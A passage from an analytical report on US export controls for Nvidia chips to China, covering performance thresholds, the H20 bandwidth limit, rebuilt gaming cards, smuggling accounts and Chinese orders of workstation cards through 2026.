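| RTX 5070 Ti, laptop version | 1,984 | 263 | 7.5 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 263 | 7.5 |
| RTX 5070, laptop version | 1,596 | 181 | 8.8 |
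| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,518 | 181 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 4,800, only the RTX 5090 needs a notification. A threshold of 2,400 would add the next five products in the table, two of them laptop chips. It would also cover the PlayStation 5 Pro, which Sony rates at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of exactly 2,400. A threshold of 1,600 would add the RTX 5070, a mid-range card that Nvidia launched at $549, and the laptop version of the RTX 5070 Ti. Office laptops would still be far below the limit. Microsoft requires 40 trillion operations per second for its "Copilot+" label, a TPP of about 320 at 8 bits.

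Abolishing the exemption would cover the same products as lowering the threshold to 1,600, but it would restrict them more. Every product in the table with a TPP of 1,600 or more also has a PD above 5.92, so an RTX 5070 would move straight into the license tier, alongside the H100. Current gaming cards are denser than the A100 because they use newer manufacturing processes.

The effects would also extend beyond China. CSET counts 44 countries, plus Macau, to which exporting chips in the license tier requires a license. The U.S. government would approve most applications for countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, but importers of gaming laptops there would still have to wait for a license.

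Manufacturers also assemble many of the world's laptops in China, and sending a chip to a Chinese factory is an export even if the finished laptop goes to Germany. BIS anticipated a similar problem with data-center chips and in 2023 issued a temporary general license, valid until the end of 2025, that let foreign companies continue assembling and testing controlled chips in the restricted countries for customers elsewhere. The license did not cover companies headquartered in China. If the tiers included gaming laptops, BIS would need a much broader arrangement.

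The additional cards that a lower threshold would keep out of Chinese clusters are fairly weak. By TPP, one H100 equals 4.4 RTX 5080s or eight RTX 5070s. Training commonly uses 32-bit running sums, which gaming cards process at half speed, and on that basis one H100 equals about nine RTX 5080s or sixteen RTX 5070s. The RTX 5070 also has only 12 GB of memory. As BIS lowers the threshold further, it affects more ordinary customers, and each newly covered card would contribute less to a cluster.

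*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could reduce the number by roughly two-thirds. But it projects that the whole stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips China will make itself. If this is right, a much lower threshold would bring a modest benefit and considerably burden other buyers. The forecast is uncertain, however, and covers only consumer cards. Chinese companies have since ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, as Stan reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

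### Telling gaming chips from AI chips

A technical test that separated gaming chips from AI chips would let BIS drop the vague phrase "designed or marketed" and avoid restricting ordinary customers. IAPS argues that nobody has proposed a good enough test, because chip designers would adapt their products to any precise definition. It advises BIS to keep the current distinction for now and look for a technical replacement.

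The cards' specifications support this view. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has more than three times the TPP of the L4, a data-center card, as well as a higher PD, more memory (32 GB compared with 24 GB) and about six times the memory bandwidth. Any minimum on one of these measures that covered the L4 would also cover the RTX 5090. Similarly, a PD minimum that covered the A100, a stronger AI chip, would also cover the RTX 5070, since the A100's PD is 6.0 and the RTX 5070's is 7.5.

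One reply is that BIS doesn't need to catch every data-center card, because large-scale training matters most. The main training chips have stacked memory and fast dedicated links, and no current gaming card has either, so a test based on these features would sort today's products quite well. It would probably work less well once in force. The L20, a data-center card, has neither feature, and a manufacturer could build a much stronger card along the same lines. Engineers can also make training depend less on fast links, for instance by using long pipelines.

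BIS could also score chips by the kind of arithmetic that training uses. If it counted only 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit running sums, the A100, the H100 and the L4 would keep their scores, but the RTX 5090 would drop from 6,704 to about 3,350 and the RTX 5070 from 1,976 to about 990, because Nvidia's gaming cards do this arithmetic at half speed. A threshold of 1,600 would then cover the L4 and, among the desktop gaming cards in the table, only the RTX 5090, the RTX 5080 and perhaps the AMD card, depending on how it handles running sums. This would be an improvement, but the half speed is a product decision by Nvidia rather than a fundamental difference between the chips. Training can also tolerate less accurate sums. When DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit arithmetic, the chips kept the running sums at reduced precision, and DeepSeek's software corrected for this at regular intervals.

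IAPS also proposes that manufacturers limit the AI performance of gaming cards. Nvidia has done this with some cards in recent years, and it has a commercial reason to do so, because companies that can't use gaming cards have to buy more expensive data-center chips. If gaming cards became clearly worse at AI, BIS could write a simpler test. But IAPS notes that the incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only AI hardware that American companies could sell in China.

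Until then, IAPS recommends that BIS refuse the notification exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. This is harder to design around than a formula because officials can judge the card as a whole. But they can do so only if the card's TPP is at least 4,800, and Nvidia has already sold a strong card, the RTX 4090D, just below that threshold.

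## The H20 and the 2025 limit on memory bandwidth

Nvidia met the density rule by reducing the H20's processing speed, but had no reason to weaken its memory or the links between chips, which the rule didn't measure. The H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
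| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |

Both chips use stacked memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It sits close to the processor, which gives data a much wider path, according to Scientific American.

The H20's links are fast relative to its arithmetic. When eight H20s share one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic takes 18 milliseconds at peak speed and exchanging data between the chips takes 1.0 millisecond. Utilization is then about 95 percent, compared with a little over 70 percent for H100s. A company that trains on H20s needs many more chips, but the chips spend little time waiting for data from each other.

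The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suspects that the Chinese company Tencent has trained a large model on H20s. Tencent's published code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, though the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. Training the whole model reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H20s could do in about 68 days at 40 percent utilization.

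### Why generating text depends on memory

To produce one token with the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, a chip has to read 70 GB from memory but performs only about 140 billion operations, two per parameter. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so at peak speed one token takes:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
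| Arithmetic | 0.47 ms | 0.07 ms |

With a single user, the arithmetic units of the H20 and the H100 are almost idle, and the H20 finishes first because its memory is about 20 percent faster. IFP's claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference comes from a 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate and matches the ratio of the two chips' memory speeds.

The H20 loses this lead when a chip serves many people with short texts, because each extra user adds arithmetic but no reading from memory. On an H20, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at 37 users, and output can't exceed about 2,100 tokens per second. An H100 reaches that point at about 295 users, and its limit is about 14,000 tokens per second.

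The H20 regains its advantage on long texts. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, and the chip has to read this store each time it adds a token. Each user needs a separate store, which in the example model takes up about 5.2 GB for a 32,000-token text at 8 bits per number. Each additional user then adds 1.3 milliseconds of reading on an H20 but only 0.8 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reading from memory remains the bottleneck however many users there are. One chip has room for only a few such stores, so operators spread them over a server. DeepSeek's models gain less from the H20's memory because they compress the store, which reduces reading but adds arithmetic.

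The H20 is also slow at reading prompts. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read them. A 10,000-token prompt takes at least 4.7 seconds on an H20 and at least 0.7 seconds on an H100. The claim that the H20 is "20 percent faster at inference" is therefore true for generating text for a few users or from long contexts, but not for inference in general.

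### Inference as a part of model development

IFP argues that US officials wrote the controls when inference played little part in building advanced models, and that this has changed. Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate a model's attempts at tasks, and each attempt by a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens. Developers also have models write synthetic data (text for training other models), and generating that data is entirely inference.

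A company with some H800s and many H20s could divide this work between them. The H20s would generate the attempts, and the H800s, which do arithmetic much faster, would train the model on them. The two groups would only have to exchange text and, occasionally, a new copy of the parameters.

### An order for 1.3 million chips

In April 2025, IFP urged the government to stop a large pending order of H20s. The news site The Information had reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth. Assuming an average price of about $12,000, IFP estimated the order at 1.33 million chips, on top of roughly a million already in China.

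The estimate is rough. heise online's *Cat and mouse* puts the price at $10,000 to $12,000, and at $10,000 each, $16 billion would buy 1.6 million chips. If the $16 billion included servers or network equipment, it covered fewer chips. Nvidia may also have delivered part of the order. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter ending April 27, or about 380,000 chips at IFP's price. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s.

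IFP also calls the order more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis. That comparison counts chips, and Colossus used H100s, as IFP notes. In peak arithmetic performance, 1.33 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s, or one Colossus. In memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.6 million H100s. The first figure is the better guide to the capacity the order would have added for training on ordinary text, and the second is better for generating long texts.

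Nvidia counters that if it can't sell in China, Huawei will. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for them, which makes switching expensive. Each sale Nvidia makes is also one that Huawei doesn't get. Tom's Hardware adds that H20 sales could slow the spread of Chinese AI hardware to other countries, where Huawei might otherwise set the standards.

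IFP's argument was stronger in 2025, at least for the short term. IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had parts for only about a million of them. Chinese companies could not have replaced the H20s quickly. Huawei has since closed some of the gap. According to the research group Epoch AI, its Ascend 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has 144 GB of memory and matches the H20's memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s. But Nvidia's argument also assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies keep depending on American chips, and events after July 2025 are evidence against that.

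### A limit without a published rule

The US government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025). The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It also restricted AMD's MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*.

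BIS apparently sent "is informed" letters, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes as private notices that create a license requirement for the recipient. BIS published no rule at the time. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the license requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that reaches the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The filing gives no figures for these bandwidths.

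The figures became public through Intel, which told Chinese customers when its chips would need a license. The Financial Times obtained the figures, and investingLive repeated them from a Reuters summary. The most official text with the same three numbers is the House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced that October. It has not become law. The bill lists the limits alongside the TPP and PD tiers, and a chip that reaches any one of them counts as advanced.

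The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the two kinds of bandwidth in January 2026, in its rule on the H200. Memory bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and its working memory, whether or not the memory is stacked. Interconnect bandwidth covers all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, including PCIe. On those definitions, the H20 and the L20, Nvidia's weaker data-center card for China, compare with the limits as follows:

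| GB/s | License needed from | H20 | L20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 | 864 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 | 1,028 | 64 |
| Both together | 1,700 | 5,028 | 928 |

The H20 is far over the first and third limits but slightly under the second. The L20 is under all three. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) found that Chinese cloud companies could no longer get the H20 and that demand for the L20 was steady for inference and training small models.

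The combined limit matters most for clusters. A chip with just under 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth can have only about 300 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, half of what the original 2022 rule allowed. BIS dropped its interconnect condition in 2023, but the combined limit imposes a stricter one on any chip that uses its full allowance of memory bandwidth.

IFP had proposed controlling chips like the H20 by either limiting memory bandwidth or restricting every data-center chip that comes with an export-controlled type of HBM. It proposed the HBM test because BIS had restricted separate HBM stacks in December 2024 but still let Nvidia sell them attached to a processor. That test would have been simpler than a bandwidth limit but easier to avoid. According to heise online, Nvidia's graphics chips reach 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s with GDDR7, the memory in its current gaming cards. An HBM test would miss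 such a card, while a limit of 1.4 TB/s covers it.

### From a license requirement to a standstill

In July 2025, three months after the license requirement took effect, US officials said they would lift the controls on the H20 as part of a trade agreement with China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Former officials from both parties, including Matt Pottinger, wrote that the April decision to impose the requirement had been right. The H20 still needed a license, and the government granted the first ones in August, according to Nvidia's annual report.

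By then Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia about possible hidden features in the chip, and they discouraged companies from buying it. Three months later, sales under the licenses had reached only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's quarterly report. That is about 4,000 chips at IFP's price.

The licensing policy that BIS adopted for the H200 in January 2026 also covers "less advanced chips", but only those on sale in the United States, and it caps exports to China at half of a chip's American shipments. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so its cap would be close to zero.

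AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The Hopper generation includes the H20, H100 and H200. Kress gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200 as well. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher whom Technopolis News cites, says the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry. The H20s available to Chinese companies are therefore mostly those that arrived before April 2025, which probably number well over a million.

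### What a bandwidth limit adds

Under the limits on TPP and PD alone, a Chinese buyer needed 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100, but less than one to match its memory bandwidth. With the 2025 limit of 1,400 GB/s per chip, a buyer needs 2.4 chips to match that bandwidth. The new limit meaningfully strengthens the controls and places little burden on other buyers, because few people outside data centers use chips with HBM.

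The limit doesn't stop aggregation, however, because memory bandwidth adds up across chips, as arithmetic throughput does. Suppose four chips at the limit each hold a quarter of the 70-billion-parameter model. They read their shares simultaneously in 12.5 milliseconds, but they also have to combine partial results twice in each of the 80 layers. With one user these exchanges are tiny, and if each takes 20 microseconds, they add 3.2 milliseconds. The four chips then need 15.7 milliseconds per token, less than the 17.5 of a single H20. With a hundred users, the exchanges would take about 9 milliseconds over a current PCIe connection, a noticeable but not prohibitive loss.

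The limit has more effect on very large models, which need dozens of lower-tier chips per copy and so depend on the links between servers. For these models, it mainly slows the answer each user gets. Slower answers hurt a chatbot company and, to some degree, reinforcement learning, where training may have to wait for the longest attempts to finish. They matter much less for generating synthetic data, because no user is waiting and a developer can run many slow copies side by side.

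The bandwidth limit leaves training on ordinary text largely unrestricted, because that training depends on arithmetic, which the limit doesn't restrict, and engineers can use long pipelines to compensate for slow links. Nvidia has since designed workstation cards for China with memory bandwidth just under 1.4 TB/s. The rules still don't add up bandwidth across a data center. The total in the November 2026 rule on remote access includes only TPP, as Morrison Foerster explains, and the rule appears not to cover the H20, which IFP places outside the relevant control classes.

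It is also unclear whether the limit applies to gaming cards. Moolenaar's bill would exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the RTX 5090, which has 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia mentioned no such exemption in its filing, and in August 2025 it released a version of the card for China, the RTX 5090D V2, with 1,344 GB/s. Nvidia may have read the private letter as covering gaming cards too.

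## Gaming cards rebuilt for data centers

The RTX 5090D V2 is the third gaming card that Nvidia has weakened for China, after the RTX 4090D and the RTX 5090D. With each card, Nvidia reduced little besides the specifications the export rules covered at the time.

| Card | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | PCIe, both directions (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | stopped in 2023 |
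| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | allowed by the US |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | never began |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | stopped in 2025 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 | 128 | allowed by the US, perhaps not by China |

Nvidia got the RTX 4090D under the TPP limit of 4,800 by switching off about a tenth of the chip's processing units. The RTX 5090D, from January 2025, has as many active units as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia capped its AI arithmetic at about 71 percent of the RTX 5090's speed, a change that barely affects games. Asia Times reports that Washington blocked this card too. Its memory bandwidth is probably the reason, since it exceeds the April 2025 limit of 1,400 GB/s.

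Nvidia cut the RTX 5090D V2's memory by a quarter, which also cut its bandwidth by a quarter. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026), a Russian review, found the card only about 5 percent slower than the RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions. The cuts matter mainly for AI. The next card down, the RTX 5080, is weak enough that Nvidia can sell it in China unchanged.

Under the density rule, exporters formally need only notify BIS to ship the RTX 4090 or 5090 to China. If BIS objects, the exporter can still apply for a license, and BIS reviews applications for gaming cards case by case. News reports usually call both cards "banned" in China, and in practice Nvidia sells neither there.

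The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the procedure in April 2024. A notification now covers repeated shipments only up to the quantity and value listed in it. Exporters must also submit one for shipments to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies are located. In CSET's example, an exporter could no longer send RTX 4090s to Baidu's Vietnamese subsidiary without notifying the bureau.

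China may have closed its own market to the V2. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, citing the Financial Times, reports that China stopped granting import permits for the card on May 15, 2026, and that Chinese AI companies had been using it for training and inference. The Financial Times relied on a document and two people familiar with the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. But Chinese customs had published no notice. In June, Mujtaba's *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (2026) reported that the Chinese card maker Colorful denied the ban and said it was still making and selling the card. Both accounts could be true if Colorful was using chips already in the country, but that is a guess.

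### The 70-teraflop limit

The US did not ban exports of the RTX 4090D to China in spring 2024, as PC Gamer's corrected article *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) explains. Some reports had mistakenly claimed that a new limit of 70 teraflops (trillion operations per second) banned the card, which reaches 73.5.

The number came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's April 4, 2024 corrections to the 2023 rules. The document reprinted the control entry for whole computers, which includes a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops". The limit wasn't new and doesn't apply to individual graphics cards.

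The two figures also measure different things. Weighted teraflops measure speed on 64-bit numbers, adjusted for the type of processor, while the 73.5 teraflops is the card's speed on 32-bit numbers. Gaming cards are very slow at 64-bit arithmetic. An RTX 4090D performs about 1.1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a computer with eight of them would score less than 10 weighted teraflops.

The reports seemed plausible because Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned an AI chip around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The RTX 4090D was such a redesign, but PC Gamer reports that Nvidia could keep selling it.

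### From gaming board to server board

A gaming card is awkward to use in a server. Large versions of the RTX 4090 take up the space of four expansion slots, and most have open fans that blow hot air into the case and onto neighboring cards.

Chinese workshops began to deal with this in late 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes one factory, based on the account of a forum user who visited it. Workers took the GPU and memory chips off finished gaming cards and put them on more compact boards. The rebuilt cards took up two slots and had blower coolers, which push air out through the end of the card. The old boards and coolers sold second-hand, sometimes for less than $50. Leaked photographs showed pallets of cards from several brands.

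Later versions have twice the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* covers a Russian YouTuber's examination of an RTX 4090 with 48 GB instead of 24. The board resembles the older RTX 3090's, with memory chips on both sides. The card worked with Nvidia's ordinary gaming drivers. The YouTuber links this kind of modification to internal Nvidia software that hackers stole.

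The RTX 5090 followed in 2025. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* describes a video from a Chinese company that moves the chips to new boards mostly by machine. Khan estimates from the look of the operation that the company has "probably" converted thousands of cards.

### What rebuilding changes

Suppose a server has room for eight two-slot cards, or four of the largest gaming versions.

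| | Four original RTX 4090s | Eight rebuilt RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory (GB) | 96 | 384 |
| Total TPP | 21,140 | 42,280 |
| TPP per card | 5,285 | 5,285 |
| Memory bandwidth per card (GB/s) | 1,008 | 1,008 |
| PCIe per card, both directions (GB/s) | 64 | 64 |

The second kind of server has twice the arithmetic throughput and four times the memory of the first. Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 1,120 GB of memory, which would require 12 servers of the first kind but only three of the second. The extra memory also allows the cluster layout with 32 chips per copy of the model, which requires 35 GB on each chip.

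For inference, the larger memory reduces the number of cards needed but doesn't make each card faster. At 8 bits per parameter, the model needs 70 GB, which fits on two rebuilt cards. Each card reads 35 GB for every token, which takes 35 milliseconds. Four ordinary cards read 17.5 GB each and finish in half the time. The rebuilt cards suit a company that wants to run a big model cheaply and can accept slower answers.

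None of the export limits depends on memory size, so the extra memory doesn't change a card's rating. The board's design could matter, since Nvidia would need a license to export the RTX 4090D as a server card, but the workshops rebuild the cards after they are exported.

Rebuilding doesn't improve the links between cards either. Eight RTX 4090s that split each layer of the model and exchange data over PCIe reach at most about 53 percent utilization, even if they can use the full speed of the connection. But Nvidia's standard drivers don't let one RTX 4090 write directly into another's memory, so the data has to go through the computer's main memory.

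The RTX 5090 does somewhat better because its PCIe connection is twice as fast. By the same calculation, eight of them would need 12.8 milliseconds to compute a layer and 7.3 to exchange data, a utilization of 64 percent. The total of 20.1 milliseconds is still over five times the 3.7 that eight H100s need with NVLink. Researchers have trained models on RTX 4090s with methods that exchange less data, and those methods matter more for a large cluster than the new boards do.

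### Driver terms, heat and failures

Since late 2017, the license for Nvidia's gaming drivers has prohibited their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. This is a contract term, not part of US export law. The driver doesn't block data-center use, as the 48 GB card shows. To enforce the term, Nvidia would have to find the user and take legal action, probably in a Chinese court. The clause may deter a large company that buys data-center chips from Nvidia and wants to stay on good terms, but it is unlikely to stop a small operator who bought the cards from a workshop.

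Buyers of rebuilt cards can't expect the original manufacturer to honor its warranty, so they depend on the workshop or seller for repairs.

The heat from a single card is manageable. Tom's Hardware reports that the 48 GB RTX 4090 stayed at 70 °C in a half-hour test, with its memory at 86 °C. The fan ran at over 5,000 revolutions per minute and was as loud as 65 decibels, which matters little in a data center. But a short test on one card can't show how hot eight would get in one case, where they would give off about 3.6 kilowatts for weeks at a time. Newer cards run even hotter, and the RTX 5090D V2 that Воробьев tested can draw 576 watts.

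No one has published failure rates for rebuilt cards, though these could determine whether the cards are suitable for long training runs. When chips train one model together, the failure of one can stop all of them. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 new H100s, and most came from hardware faults. Rebuilt cards may well fail more often, because a workshop has removed their chips and soldered them on again. Failures are less of a problem for inference, because a broken card stops only one copy of the model.

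### Prices and idle data centers

Gaming cards became much more expensive in China and elsewhere. The later prices here come from Tom's Hardware, The Next Web and TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026).

| Card | Market | Price |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | US launch, 2022 | $1,599 |
| RTX 4090 | China, late 2023 | over $2,700 |
| RTX 4090 with 48 GB | Russia, 2025 | about $4,400 |
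| RTX 5090 | US launch, 2025 | $1,999 |
| RTX 5090 | South Korean gray market, May 2026 | $5,300 |
| RTX 5090 | United States, October 2026 | usually over $7,000 |

The rebuilt card was cheap for one with 48 GB of memory. Nvidia's 48 GB workstation card from the same generation, the RTX 6000 Ada, launched at $6,800.

In 2025, Tech-Critter reported that Chinese data centers had more 48 GB RTX 4090Ds than they could use, and that some companies were refurbishing the cards and selling them as new. According to the report, a data center needs to use more than 70 percent of its capacity to make a profit, but usage was below 20 percent. It would have taken years to recover the cost of the cards by renting them out, so selling them brought in money sooner.

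The report is third-hand, from DigiTimes Asia by way of Tom's Hardware, and doesn't say how many cards were involved. If it is accurate, some operators had more gaming-card capacity in 2025 than customers wanted to rent, but it doesn't show whether customers disliked the cards or operators had built too much. Demand was strong a year later, when Chinese companies had bought over a million gaming and workstation cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*.

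### Legal and smuggled cards

Many rebuilt cards reached China legally. The factory that Tom's Hardware described in 2023 reportedly received its RTX 4090s before the restrictions took effect, so it was adapting legal stock rather than evading the ban, despite the article's title. The RTX 4090Ds in the idle data centers were also legal exports, even if their memory was later changed.

US rules also cover transfers within China. Since April 2024, an exception has allowed cards like the RTX 4090 to be transferred there without a notification, but only if the chip isn't designed or marketed for data centers. It is unclear whether a card still qualifies once a workshop has turned it into a server board.

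Nvidia has never sold the RTX 5090 in China, so a workshop there with a large supply almost certainly has smuggled cards. A rebuilt RTX 4090 is harder to trace, because it could have been imported legally in early 2023 or smuggled in two years later.

The most detailed account of the illegal trade is *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, which the American hardware site Gamers Nexus published as a video in August 2025 and as text that December. The site's reporters traveled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They met middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and repairers who salvage chips from broken cards and sometimes add memory. Gamers Nexus doesn't count the repair shops as part of the black market, because they repair whatever customers bring in. Owning or selling the cards is not a crime in China.

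The reporters spoke to a Chinese citizen living in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped out the GPUs and shipped them to Chinese companies in violation of US export law. One of the site's viewers met another smuggler, who tested GPUs in a Prius that he drove around several western states.

These interviews are good evidence of how the trade works but provide little information about its size. The site estimates that the trade is worth billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI GPUs in general, so it doesn't show how many gaming cards reach China this way.

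### Identification at the counter

A smuggler can buy an RTX 5090 in an American retail shop, but at least one retailer has started to check its customers. TechSpot reports that a Reddit user wrote in early October 2026 that the chain Micro Center had required a signed declaration and a scan of a driver's license before selling them a computer with an RTX 5090. The store manager said the process was two days old. Morales (2026), in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, adds that the buyer had to disclose where the card would be installed.

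The form requires the buyer to promise that the product will stay in the United States and to name anyone else who will use it. The form covers complete computers, which makes sense because the export rules apply to a computer that contains a controlled chip as well as to the chip itself.

The evidence for the policy is mainly this one buyer's account and a photograph of the form, and Micro Center had not commented by October 3. Two other users said that the chain refuses to sell the card to anyone who has bought one before. The form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but the government doesn't appear to require it, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

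Such checks could make it slower and riskier to collect cards one at a time. A signed pledge would also help prosecutors prove that a buyer knew about the export restrictions. The pledge would not affect shops in other countries, and a buyer who keeps the promise for two years may then sell the card to someone who doesn't.

The form has no space for the card's serial number, as the Chinese report *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (快科技, 2026) points out. If investigators found the card in Shenzhen, the form alone wouldn't lead them to the buyer. Even a recorded serial number might not help if it was printed on the original board and a workshop had thrown that board away.

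## The RTX 6000D and RTX Pro 5500: workstation cards ordered by the million

Chinese companies can get high-memory Nvidia cards from Nvidia as well as from workshops. In September 2025 Nvidia began shipping them the RTX 6000D, a workstation card with 84 GB of memory, which is 36 GB more than a rebuilt RTX 4090 has and 4 GB more than an H100 has. It sold poorly, but a year later Chinese companies ordered millions of a very similar card, the RTX Pro 5500.

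### Weak demand in 2025

Nvidia developed the RTX 6000D partly to replace the H20, which had needed an export license since April 2025. The card uses conventional graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit that the US government had set that month. JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would produce 1.5 million of the cards in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected 2 million.

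Some of China's largest technology companies decided not to order any, according to CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters report. Two people who knew about the purchasing talks called the card expensive for what it does. They added that samples had performed worse than the RTX 5090, which smugglers were selling in China for less than half the price. The figures in the report show what the buyers were comparing:

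| September 2025 | Price | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Price per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000D | about $7,000 | 84 | 1,398 | about $5 |
| RTX 5090, gray market | under $3,500 | 32 | 1,792 | under $2 |
| H20 | $10,000 to $12,000 | 96 | 4,000 | $2.50 to $3 |

The RTX 6000D had the lowest price per gigabyte of memory but by far the highest price per unit of memory bandwidth. One card can hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter but takes 50 milliseconds to read it for each token. Three RTX 5090s would have cost at most 50% more and read the model in 13 milliseconds, plus the time to exchange partial results.

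The companies also had little reason to place large orders for the RTX 6000D while they hoped to get better chips. Washington had agreed in July to license the H20 again, though shipments had not resumed. Nvidia was seeking approval for the B30A, a data-center chip that would reportedly deliver up to six times the H20's performance for twice the price.

### Beijing's instruction

In the week that shipments began, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Several had indicated they would buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The card therefore had some customers, though far fewer than the banks had predicted, and it's impossible to say how many more it would have had if the regulator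 had not intervened.

Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction that the Financial Times had first reported that the instruction covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word. The RTX 6000D is the only chip the instruction is known to have covered. The instruction was part of a wider campaign. That same week Beijing accused Nvidia of breaking China's anti-monopoly law, and officials had already summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain why they were buying H20s.

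### The orders of 2026

The Financial Times found that by October 2026, Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a year. China had doubled its own production of AI chips in 2026, but its biggest technology companies still couldn't get enough, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the same report. The cards' combined performance depends on the mix of models, which isn't public. A million RTX 5080s would have the same total TPP as about 230,000 H100s, and a million RTX 5090D V2s would have the same as 300,000.

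Nvidia added the RTX Pro 5500 to its range that September without a press release. Five weeks later, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of them. The companies were paying about $11,400 per card, and total Chinese orders had passed 6 million, according to two of the sources Stan summarizes.

The new card was hardly better than the RTX 6000D, which these companies had turned down. Its specifications indicate similar performance, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*. It has the same memory capacity and bandwidth but costs about 60 percent more. At $11,400, the buyers are paying more than $8 per GB/s of bandwidth, around three times what they paid per GB/s for the H20 in 2025.

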